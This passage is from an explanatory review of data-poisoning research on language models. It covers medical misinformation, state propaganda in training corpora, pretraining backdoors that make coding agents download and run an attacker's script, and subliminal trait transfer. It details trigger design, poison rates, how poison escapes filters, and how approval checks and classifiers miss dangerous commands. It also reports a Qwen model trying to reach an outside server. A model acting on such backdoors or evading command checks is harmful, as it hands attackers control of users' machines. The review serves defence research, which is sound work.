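This payload is most serious when it targets facts that people act on. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, an open corpus that many developers have used for pretraining. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to produce medical errors than models trained on the clean corpus.

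The poisoned models nevertheless matched the clean ones on the public benchmarks routinely used for medical language models. This is probably because a benchmark covers a whole field with few questions on each subject, and an attacker's errors may fall on subjects it barely covers or omits. A developer who chose between two versions of a corpus by benchmark scores, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb, would have had no reason to prefer the clean version.

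The poisoning rate is 0.001%, which is also the rate Zhang and colleagues used for each comparison and the lowest rate Graf and colleagues tried. All three experiments found a measurable effect when this share of a corpus pushed in one direction, but they agree only roughly because they define an effect differently.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence, which compares what a model writes with a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things, for example a link recording that a certain drug treats a certain disease. If a model's answer asserts a relationship that the graph does not contain, the check flags the answer. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. If the 91.9% is the recall *R*, the formula F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) gives a precision of

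*P* = (0.857 × 0.919) / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80,

and about one flagged passage in five was acceptable.

This check works on a model's answers, not its training text. It still looks like a promising filter for poisoned pages because, unlike the standard pretraining filters, it evaluates a text's claims. Applying it to web pages would raise several difficulties.

The most obvious limit of checking claims against databases of facts is coverage. Medicine has unusually good databases of settled facts. A table of land areas would settle the claim about Texas and California, but no database records whether one brand of printer is better than another, because the answer depends on what the buyer wants. An attacker who wants to sell something rarely needs to state a false fact. Half of the comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and most of the claims about car and aircraft makers in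 Graf and colleagues' work, are opinions or loose generalisations that a fact-checker could neither confirm nor refute.

Web pages also mention false claims without asserting them. An article that debunks a vaccine myth has to state the myth, and a history of quack medicine has to state the false claims it covers. A filter that looks for false relationships would tend to flag these pages, much as Mendu and colleagues' classifier, HarmFormer, flagged news reports about hate. A correct finding that is newer than the database also looks like an error.

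Because the poison is rare, most deletions would be mistakes, as with toxicity and code filters. If one medical page in a thousand contained a planted falsehood, and deleting every page a check flagged removed 92% of those pages and 5% of the sound ones, about one deletion in 55 would be correct. Errors do less harm when the check runs on answers, as Alber and colleagues intended. A company can withhold a flagged answer or attach a warning to it, and the sound medical text stays in the corpus. The check also has to cover only the answers to questions users actually ask.

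A language model could read pages more flexibly than a database lookup, as some did when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had them review faulty code. But a model that learned its facts from the web is a poor judge of falsehoods that are already widespread there. Such a model would work best on claims that contradict nearly everything else in the corpus, and the surrounding clean text probably does the most to correct those same claims.

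### Propaganda in search results and in training data

Governments have more text and more patience than the attackers in these experiments, and since 2025 many reports have described state propaganda as poisoning chatbots. Most of these reports concern live web search, where a chatbot may find a propaganda page and repeat its claims. The model's weights do not change, and the developer can fix the problem by blocking the site. If the page was in the pretraining text, the claims may be in the weights, and blocking the site afterwards does not remove them.

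The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Meduza (2025), a Russian news site, covered the report under a headline about flooded training data, but the passage it quotes describes the network as "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning the pages they look up. The same month, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia references, in notes that users attach to posts on X, and in chatbot conversations. Their findings, in DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025),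 concern citations and give no evidence that any model's weights changed.

Retrieved text can change how models answer questions about territorial disputes. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, with and without retrieved articles. Wikipedia articles made the models' English answers agree more often with the reference answers in seven of eight set-ups. Articles from state media made them agree less often in eight of sixteen set-ups and more often in two. The reference answers came from Wikipedia, which gives Wikipedia articles an advantage. The models were several generations old by 2026. Surprisingly, answers differed most between languages when each model read a country's English-language articles, which governments write mainly for foreigners.

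#### Traces in trained models

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a source of training data, held 37 English pages from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A Common Crawl release has roughly two billion pages, so even if one release held all 40,000, they would make up about 0.002% of it. These counts alone are weak evidence about models, since developers filter the archive heavily before training on it.

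The researchers then looked for traces in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. They gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it wrote the rest. They could not test the Pravda pages this way, because most of them are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023. Other sources gave mixed results:

- The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT with a false claim about American laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
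- It reproduced nothing from a site in Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced nothing from the news pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms. Those pages load their text with scripts, which Common Crawl does not run, so the archive stored empty pages.
- It did reproduce a press release by a Chinese state broadcaster that the same firms had distributed in plain text.

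DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and supports the warning with the finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model. But the payload in that finding was gibberish after a trigger, which is different from a political belief. The test shows that the RT article, or copies of it, probably reached Meta's training data. It doesn't show whether Llama would repeat the claim to a user who asked about the laboratories, since the rest of the training data would also affect the answer. The Doppelgänger result suggests that filtering, deduplication or obscurity kept most of one campaign from leaving a detectable trace. No published test has shown that the Pravda network changed the weights of any model.

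Ordinary state media, published openly for years, have a much larger presence. Li, Haider and colleagues searched the filtered FineWeb corpora and found 118 million articles from state news websites in 136 countries. These pages had passed FineWeb's quality rules, as expected, because the rules favor text similar to professional news. State media made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but over that period the share of those pages from outlets whose governments control the editorial line rose from 39% to 93%.

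The researchers attribute the last steep rise, which began in late 2024, mainly to independent public broadcasters that stopped letting crawlers read their sites. They applied each outlet's 2025 rating to every year, and the 2025 ratings had just moved the US Agency for Global Media's broadcasters into the controlled group. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%, so most of it remains. Although nobody designed them as a filter, thousands of publishers' decisions about crawlers have probably changed the political balance of the corpus more than any toxicity or quality rule.

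Smaller languages are much more exposed. State outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the corpus, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. In Uyghur and Belarusian, a little under 60% of the state-outlet pages come from controlled outlets. A high share does not always mean propaganda. State outlets also supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of those come from independent public broadcasters.

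The best evidence that such text changes models comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for passages that match media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, and in up to 24% of documents that mention political leaders or institutions. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute only 0.2% of Chinese pages to state outlets, but they used a different corpus and counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and Yang's team matched text wherever it appeared. If the difference in methods accounts for most of the gap, much of this material reaches corpora through other sites that reprint it, and a blocklist of official addresses would miss it.

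To test the effect, they continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original's nearly 80% of the time (50% would mean no change). The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. These documents came last and weren't mixed with other text, so the experiment is closer to fine-tuning than to scattering a few thousand pages through a corpus. The model also received no post-training afterward.

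Waight and colleagues also audited commercial chatbots, which have been through post-training. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answered more favourably to the government in the local language where the press was less free. The researchers call this last result correlational. The gap between languages could also have other causes, since censorship shapes what private citizens write as well as what state media publish, and developers may do less post-training in Chinese than in English. Still, the evidence for state media influence is more coherent than the evidence for any covert network. State media text is demonstrably in the corpora, in amounts well above the poisoning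 rates in most experiments, and training on it moves a model in the direction that the audits found.

#### Filtering by source and by subject

Filters cannot check whether each page is true, so the practical methods for excluding propaganda use the page's address or its subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes using both for a model covering 34 European languages. The Latvian company Tilde first removed websites that European authorities had banned for spreading propaganda and disinformation. The remaining Russian text still contained pages hostile to the West and to Ukraine, so the researchers sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

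A topic rule like this catches reprinted propaganda that a blocklist misses, and nobody has to rule on disputed claims. It also deletes accurate Russian-language history, independent war reporting and ordinary writing by gay Russians, while leaving in slanted articles about energy prices or vaccines. The model then has fewer Russian-language sources on the deleted topics, and would have to answer Russian questions about the war mostly from text in other languages. That may be acceptable for Bergmanis and colleagues, since their corpus has plenty of Ukrainian, Polish and English text. A developer of a Uyghur or Belarusian model who deleted the state outlets would lose up to a sixth of the available web text and have much less text to replace it with.

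## Harmful commands in ordinary technical writing

If a model can act on a planted instruction, the instruction can do more damage than a planted opinion about which printer to buy. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that carries out what the model writes, for example by running it as commands in a computer's terminal. The backdoor's payload in an agent is an action. When the trigger appears, the agent runs the attacker's command with whatever access the user has given it.

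Researchers have tested a one-line command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it immediately. The installation instructions for many legitimate developer tools use a line of the same form, and administrators copy such lines into guides and forum answers. The wording does not show whether a line is malicious, because that depends on who controls the address. The owner can also replace a harmless script with a harmful one long after a crawler has stored the page.

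Such text contains nothing for a toxicity filter to detect, because a paragraph about configuring a server does not resemble the abusive comments that Soldaini and colleagues used to train theirs. Hazardous-content filters target subjects that few pages discuss and most users can do without, such as weapons biology. System administration, however, is a common subject, and developers building coding agents need their models to learn it. *FineWeb*, the corpus in the experiment below, had neither kind of filter.

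### An agent trained on poisoned text

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues tested this payload from pretraining to a working agent. They built models from scratch with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison.

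Post-training used only clean data. It began with training on about 135,000 example answers, half of them about terminal commands, and about 15,000 safety examples. It continued with direct preference optimisation on safety data and ended with reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, in which a program checked each answer and rewarded correct ones.

The team tested two triggers. One was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so an employee could set off the backdoor with a normal request.

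For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 new requests and had each model answer every request 32 times. They report the share of requests for which at least one answer contained the attacker's command, and the share of all answers that did. Each figure below is the average of three training runs, measured after all post-training, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
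|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 600 million | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 600 million | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

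(The range of zero to about 16% given earlier as this study's single-attempt rate actually matches its 32-attempt rates for the rare string.)

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is closer to the risk that one user runs with one request. The two also show how successes are distributed. In one of the 4-billion-parameter models, the rare string worked on 4.0% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 32 would succeed for

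1 − (1 − 0.04)³² ≈ 73%

of requests, but the measured figure was 20%. Some requests must therefore set off the backdoor repeatedly while most never do. An evaluator would learn more from many different requests than from many repetitions of a few.

A language model judged that, in a sample of the commands, 98.5% of those for the ordinary-text trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare string would work as written. The team did not run the commands.

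The attack succeeded more often in larger models for both triggers. The researchers expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small sizes. Results also varied widely between runs. With the same poisoning rate and kind of poison, one 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the command for 24% of requests and another for 84%.

The gap between the triggers in the table is hard to interpret because the requests also differed. For the rare string, the team used routine tasks such as listing files and rejected any that involved downloading or installing software. For the ordinary-text trigger, they used requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is a natural answer. Models without poison never produced the command on any request, so the poison caused it. But the team reports results without the trigger only for the rare-string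 requests, where poisoned models gave the command in at most 0.06% of answers. It is unknown whether a poisoned model would also give the command for a setup request containing another company's path. If it did, the attack would reach more victims and be easier to discover.

Testing the pretrained model would have missed much of this. In the largest models, the ordinary-text trigger worked on 30.2% of requests after pretraining (1.3% to 85.0% across runs) and on 92.0% after the first step of post-training. The models had to learn the chat format before they could show the behaviour in it. Benchmark scores would not have revealed the problem either, since the poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and 58.3%.

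### Imitated conversations and plain prose

The results above come from poisoned documents that state a rule in prose. Each reads as ordinary technical writing, such as a forum answer or a changelog, and mentions matter-of-factly that the trigger calls for the command. The team also made poisoned documents that imitate conversations, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. These conversations used 32 public chat formats, none of which the finished agent used.

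The imitated conversations hardly worked. At 4 billion parameters, with the ordinary-text trigger, they succeeded within 32 attempts on 3.2% of requests, compared with 92.7% for the prose. With the rare-string trigger, the rates were 0.0% for the conversations and 10.5% for the prose.

Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn a pattern of response from conversations, which clean conversations in post-training overwrite, whereas they learn a belief from prose, which nothing in post-training corrects. This fits the results, but they did not test it directly. The prose was also more varied, covering 50 styles of document while the conversations covered 20.

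A filter that looks for chat formatting would therefore remove the weaker poison and keep the stronger. It might still be worth running, since much of the poison in earlier pretraining experiments had that layout. But a defender cannot assume that less conspicuous poison is less effective. It was less effective for planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but more effective for the agent payload.

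### How many documents, and how many would survive

The 250 documents that were enough to teach models to produce gibberish had no effect here, so teaching an agent to recall an exact command seems to take more text. Each of the lower-dose results below comes from a single training run. Success again means that at least one of 32 attempts worked, measured after all post-training.

| Parameters | Trigger | Corpus, tokens | Poison documents | Success |
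|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 100 billion | 250 | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because the poison makes up so little of the corpus. In their 4-billion-parameter series, however, a filter that caught 90% of the 500,000 poisoned documents would have cut the attack's success rate from 20% to about 1%. The 1.7-billion-parameter result with 50,000 documents is a reason not to rely on this estimate, and no run tested the ordinary-text trigger between 2,500 documents and the full amount. Even a 1% success rate is serious when one success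 gives an attacker control of a machine.

All these counts refer to documents that reach training. The team added the poison to *FineWeb* after its filters had run, so the experiment does not show how much of it would have survived them. The survival rates that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured for those filters give a rough range. For 500,000 pages to get through, an attacker would need to publish about 1.5 million at the 33.2% rate for raw English pages, or about 170 million at the 0.3% rate for technical documentation. *FineWeb* removes technical pages because of their form. For example, *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a dataset built on top of *FineWeb*, lists a rule that drops any page where at least two-thirds of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, as is common in changelogs and manual pages. These losses are accidental, and a developer who wanted better coverage of technical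 subjects would have good reason to relax the rules.

### Trusted sources

Hu and colleagues' proposed defences start with provenance, a record of where each text came from. They suggest that developers prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight. Filtering by source is feasible at scale, since *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in web addresses. But *FineWeb2* explains that such blocklists are meant to remove adult content. They would not exclude an attacker's new website, or an attacker's account on a respectable one.

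Giving less weight to anonymous text would harm coverage of system administration, because volunteers write much of the useful material on it in forums, code repositories and the notes that accompany software changes.

Trusted publishers can also release text that contains harmful commands. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*, a report on a Bosnian news site, describes an Israeli study of 6,214 domains belonging to defence firms, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. The researchers found 8,265 files that the companies had published to guide AI agents. Of these, 120 contained a total of 227 commands that installed unregistered packages or used unregistered domains. When the researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless code, a Fortune 500 company's system ran it within an hour. Somebody else had already used one such name to distribute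 malware. The agents read these files while working, so this was not pretraining poisoning, but a source-based filter would admit the same files to a corpus as trustworthy text.

Provenance also matters after the crawl. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to the same kind of attack. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft's researchers planted such a backdoor without any training by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. No corpus filter could prevent that, and reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that a company add text it generates midway through training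 only if it has tracked and vetted the text's provenance. This is a much smaller task than vetting a web crawl.

### Searching a corpus for the command

Developers of code corpora already scan for malware. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes running an antivirus program over the training set and removing 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. *StarCoder* (2023), on the previous model, reports removing 654 files that a detection tool had marked as unsafe, and acknowledges that undetected malicious code may remain. Antivirus signatures match known malicious code, so they miss a page that only recommends a harmful installation step, because the script itself is on the attacker's server.

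Hu and colleagues conclude that their prose poison leaves little for signature or anomaly filters to find. This is true of a single page, but their payload was a fixed string, so the same web address appeared on hundreds of thousands of pages about unrelated subjects. A developer could extract every line in the corpus that downloads and runs code, group the lines by address and count the pages for each. Popular legitimate tools would also appear near the top, but a reviewer would have to judge each address only once. An address that appears on thousands of pages and belongs to no known software project would deserve a closer look. The usual pipelines don't make this count. The *Olmo 3* team's deduplication, for example, removes repeated passages only if they are at least 500 bytes long, and a one-line command is normally much shorter.

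Hu and colleagues do not report trying such a scan on their poison, so its recall is unknown. The scan would miss an address that was legitimate at the time of the crawl but was later taken over by an attacker. It also depends on a fixed payload, as does the attack they tested. The researchers leave open whether a model can learn from pretraining text to compose a harmful command for each situation, or to hide faults in each program it writes.

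### Checking a command before it runs

Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check the agent's actions. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command, and the user's software can stop it. Hu and colleagues list human confirmation, classifiers that screen commands, lists of permitted commands, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a command can do little harm.

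Anthropic has tested human approval and a classifier for its coding agent, Claude Code. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their normal approval requests. The table also includes results from *How we built Claude Code auto mode* for an earlier version of the classifier.

| Check | Test | Dangerous actions let through |
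|---|---|---|
| Human approval | One planted command for each of 1,053 testers | 86.4% |
| Classifier | The same commands | 11% |
| Classifier, after improvements | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
| Earlier classifier | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Earlier classifier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |

Human testers asked to approve commands blocked only about 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an installation step looks routine.

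The chance that an attacker's command runs is

P(command runs | trigger) = P(agent writes it | trigger) × P(check lets it through).

The largest model produces the command on 50.9% of triggered requests in a single attempt. At that rate, a check that misses 7% of these commands would let the command run on about 3.6% of triggered requests, and human reviewers who approved it as often as the testers did would let it run on about 44%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has run the classifier against a model with this backdoor.

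The backdoor might be harder for the classifier to catch than the tests suggest. The classifier blocks code from outside sources by default and treats what the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. Yet in most of the mistakes Anthropic examined from the earlier version, that version had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In the requests for the ordinary-text trigger, users ask for a system to be set up, and some ask for a remote script without giving its address, so the user appears to have consented to the kind of action the attacker wants. The classifier is also a language model, so it might treat the command as normal if its own pretraining corpus contained the same poison, although this is only an inference.

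A sandbox that lets an agent reach only listed addresses stops this attack without anyone having to judge intent, because the attack has to fetch a script from the attacker's address. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* describes a sandbox that stopped a Qwen model from sending a test string to a server in Beijing during an October 2026 evaluation by Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Outside researchers thought the cause was more likely a habit from training than malicious intent, and nothing links the incident to poisoning.

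Isolation is inconvenient because installing software usually requires the network, and Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Companies have a reason to accept this inconvenience even if their model's training data is clean. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that researchers found a file on a customer's computer that looked like engineering notes and instructed AI agents to install malware. They reproduced the attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex without any poisoned training data.

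## Traits carried by text that never mentions them

In the agent experiment, the poison documents contained the attacker's command, so a developer could in principle have found them by searching for it. Other training text can change a model's behaviour without containing any example of that behaviour. The one-word agreements of Tan and colleagues came close to this, but the word was still an example of what the attacker wanted. In the experiments below, models learned to favour cats from lists of numbers, or to give a secret reply that no training document included.

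What a model learns from a document depends on the model's weights as well as on the words. Training adjusts those weights to make the document more probable, and the adjustment can also change the model's answers about other subjects. If these side effects differ between models, a list of numbers could shift one model's preferences but not another's. A classifier given only the list could not predict which would happen.

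Nearly all the evidence for such effects comes from fine-tuning finished assistants. Only one of these experiments involved pretraining.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues described the best-known case in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) telling it to love a certain animal, such as cats.
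2. The teacher continues thousands of short sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and count how often it names cats.

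Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed reliably between copies of GPT-4o and between copies of the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found this transfer for only four animals.

One control is the untrained model, since most models already name some animals more than others. Another is a student that learns from a teacher with a neutral system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used such a student and compared the change inside it with the change that the animal prompt causes inside the teacher. The similarity between the two changes, where 1 means the same direction, stayed at about 0.1 for the neutral student but rose steadily during training for students with a biased teacher. Fine-tuning on numbers is therefore not enough to produce the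 effect.

The rates depend heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. Students named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change, and 87% of the time with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Nief and colleagues had concluded from a similar gap that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, but Feng and colleagues also found strong transfer under full fine-tuning when they used 500,000 sequences. They report each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so an ordinary training run would probably produce a weaker one.

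New sequences also had more effect than repeated ones. Forty passes over 10,000 sequences gave the larger adapters a weaker preference than two passes over 25,800. Deduplication would therefore do little against this kind of data.

Testing can also miss a student's preference without anyone intending to hide it. Nief and colleagues used a teacher with a preference for wolves and varied the system prompt during fine-tuning and testing. The table gives the students' highest rate of naming wolves across several adapter sizes. The untrained model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

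| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| ChatGPT's | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

The strong results appear only where the two prompts match. The last column stays at 19% to 20% whichever of the other two prompts the student trained with, so those results probably reflect the ChatGPT prompt itself. A matching system prompt therefore acts much like an unintended trigger.

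### Why the teacher and student must be related

Blank and colleagues explain the effect through steering, the same kind of shift in a model's activations that Li and colleagues used to make models less toxic. For a given trait, they compute

v = average over prompts *x* of [h(trait prompt + *x*) − h(neutral prompt + *x*)],

where h is the model's internal activation. Adding v to the activations of an unprompted model makes it behave as though it had the trait prompt. It names cats more often, and it also slightly changes which numbers it prefers. A student that learns to predict the teacher's numbers can do so partly by acquiring a similar shift, and the liking for cats comes with it.

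They tested this by removing v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, and almost none of the preference passed to the student. They also reversed the corresponding shift in a trained student, which removed more than half of the preference.

The link between cats and particular numbers is an accident of one model's weights, so the direction for cats affects numbers differently in another model. When the team steered OLMo with OLMo's own direction for a trait, the model became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with that trait had written. Cloud and colleagues similarly found almost no effect when Qwen learned from GPT-4o's numbers. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models.

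Someone who posts text for a future model to learn from is unlikely to meet this condition. Pretraining starts from random weights that the developer generates for that run, so an outsider has no copy of the starting model to use as a teacher. The students in these experiments were also trained only on the teacher's numbers, whereas planted pages would be a tiny part of a web corpus. Many of those pages would be removed before training, because rules like those in *Olmo 3* drop pages with too few letters.

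The condition is much easier to meet in fine-tuning. Anyone can download an open model, give it a hidden preference and publish its answers as a training set, which developers building on the same model might then use. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to more serious traits, including a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent's environment, though it describes the transfer as sensitive to the exact set-up. It is therefore worth checking which model wrote the answers in a small instruction dataset, even if every answer looks harmless.

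### Short answers with a hidden sympathy

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the need for a shared model. Their teacher model answered ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset of 52,000 examples. A system prompt told it to write with positive sentiment towards a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and the user's message asked for short answers. The team then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 text patterns for the target. GPT-5.1-mini, given the target, rated each remaining answer three times, and the team deleted any answer with even one rating above zero.

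The remaining data looked like training for short answers, but students from other model families still picked up the sympathy for Reagan. In one test with Gemma-3-12B as the teacher, three other students named Reagan in 6%, 74% and 96% of answers to questions such as who their favourite president was. Matching models trained on clean data never named him. The team also planted a version of the sympathy that appeared only after a password.

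They then tried eleven defences on the data. These included filtering it with GPT-5.1-mini, which had been told exactly how the attack worked, having a model paraphrase every answer, comparing word frequencies with a clean version of the same dataset, and training a classifier on known poison. The classifier chose among five classes and was right only about 30% of the time. None of the defences consistently stopped the attack, though some of the same methods did stop older attacks.

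A made-up example shows why it is hard to remove such poison document by document. Suppose a biased teacher uses some word in 12% of its answers and a neutral teacher uses it in 10%. An answer with the word is then only 1.2 times as likely to come from the biased teacher, which is too little evidence to justify deleting it. In 10,000 answers, the expected count is 1,200 for the biased teacher and 1,000 for the neutral one, whose count has a standard deviation of only 30. A developer can therefore detect the bias in the whole dataset, but only by comparing it with neutral answers, and the comparison does not show which answers to delete. The simplest response is to reject the dataset.

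It may be possible to filter out this poison after all. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the data keeps subtle traces of the preference, which language-model judges and people can often identify by reading the data. Draganov and colleagues printed examples of answers that their fully informed judge removed, and some contain such traces, including British names for household goods. These traces would also explain why the sympathy transfers between models. Any model that has read enough English associates British vocabulary with Britain, whereas a slight preference for certain numbers is associated with cats only in the model that produced it. If this explanation is right, an attack that works on many models has to leave some evidence in the language, however faint.

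The effect also depended on the poison's share of the data. In tests with Gemma 3, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for gibberish payloads, where the count mattered. Draganov and colleagues used entirely poisoned datasets for their main results and did not test whether the share matters in pretraining. If it matters in the same way there, a few thousand poisoned answers scattered through a web corpus would have no noticeable effect.

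#### Choosing documents instead of writing them

Feng and colleagues also studied a method called logit-linear selection, in which nobody writes any poison. It starts from a public preference dataset, where each prompt *p* has a preferred answer *r⁺* and a rejected answer *r⁻*. A teacher π scores each pair with and without a system prompt *s* about loving owls:

*w* = [log π(*r⁺* | *p*, *s*) − log π(*r⁻* | *p*, *s*)] − [log π(*r⁺* | *p*) − log π(*r⁻* | *p*)].

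If the preferred answer is four times as probable as the rejected one with the owl prompt and twice as probable without it, then *w* = ln 4 − ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The researchers keep the high-scoring pairs and train a student on them with direct preference optimisation. The student comes to favour owls, although people wrote many of the answers on sites such as Stack Exchange long before the experiment.

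A filter for harmful or fake text can't detect this method, because every document is genuine. But the method requires control over which documents a training set leaves out, so it can be used by people who publish or curate datasets but not by those who only add pages to the web.

### Harmless answers that share a slant

Training text can also teach a model things it never states, through what its documents have in common. Betley, Cocola and colleagues studied this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) by fine-tuning models on narrow data that looks harmless. One dataset taught outdated bird taxonomy, and training on it shifted the model's apparent identity in unexpected ways. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduces another case in the open model Qwen3-14B. The training data links numbers to place names, such as the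 old German name of Gdańsk, and contains no nationalist text, but the trained model produces text about German nationalism and Nazi-era history without being asked for it.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, give detailed figures for a similar effect. They wrote right-leaning and left-leaning versions of answers to 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation, and the team checked with keywords and by hand that they stayed on the subject. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version in four passes.

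The right-leaning version moved the model's answers to the right on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects absent from the data, and the left-leaning version moved them to the left. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. On open questions about its views of various groups of people, 28% of the right-leaning model's answers were extreme, compared with none of the original's. Scores on a mathematics benchmark stayed within one percentage point.

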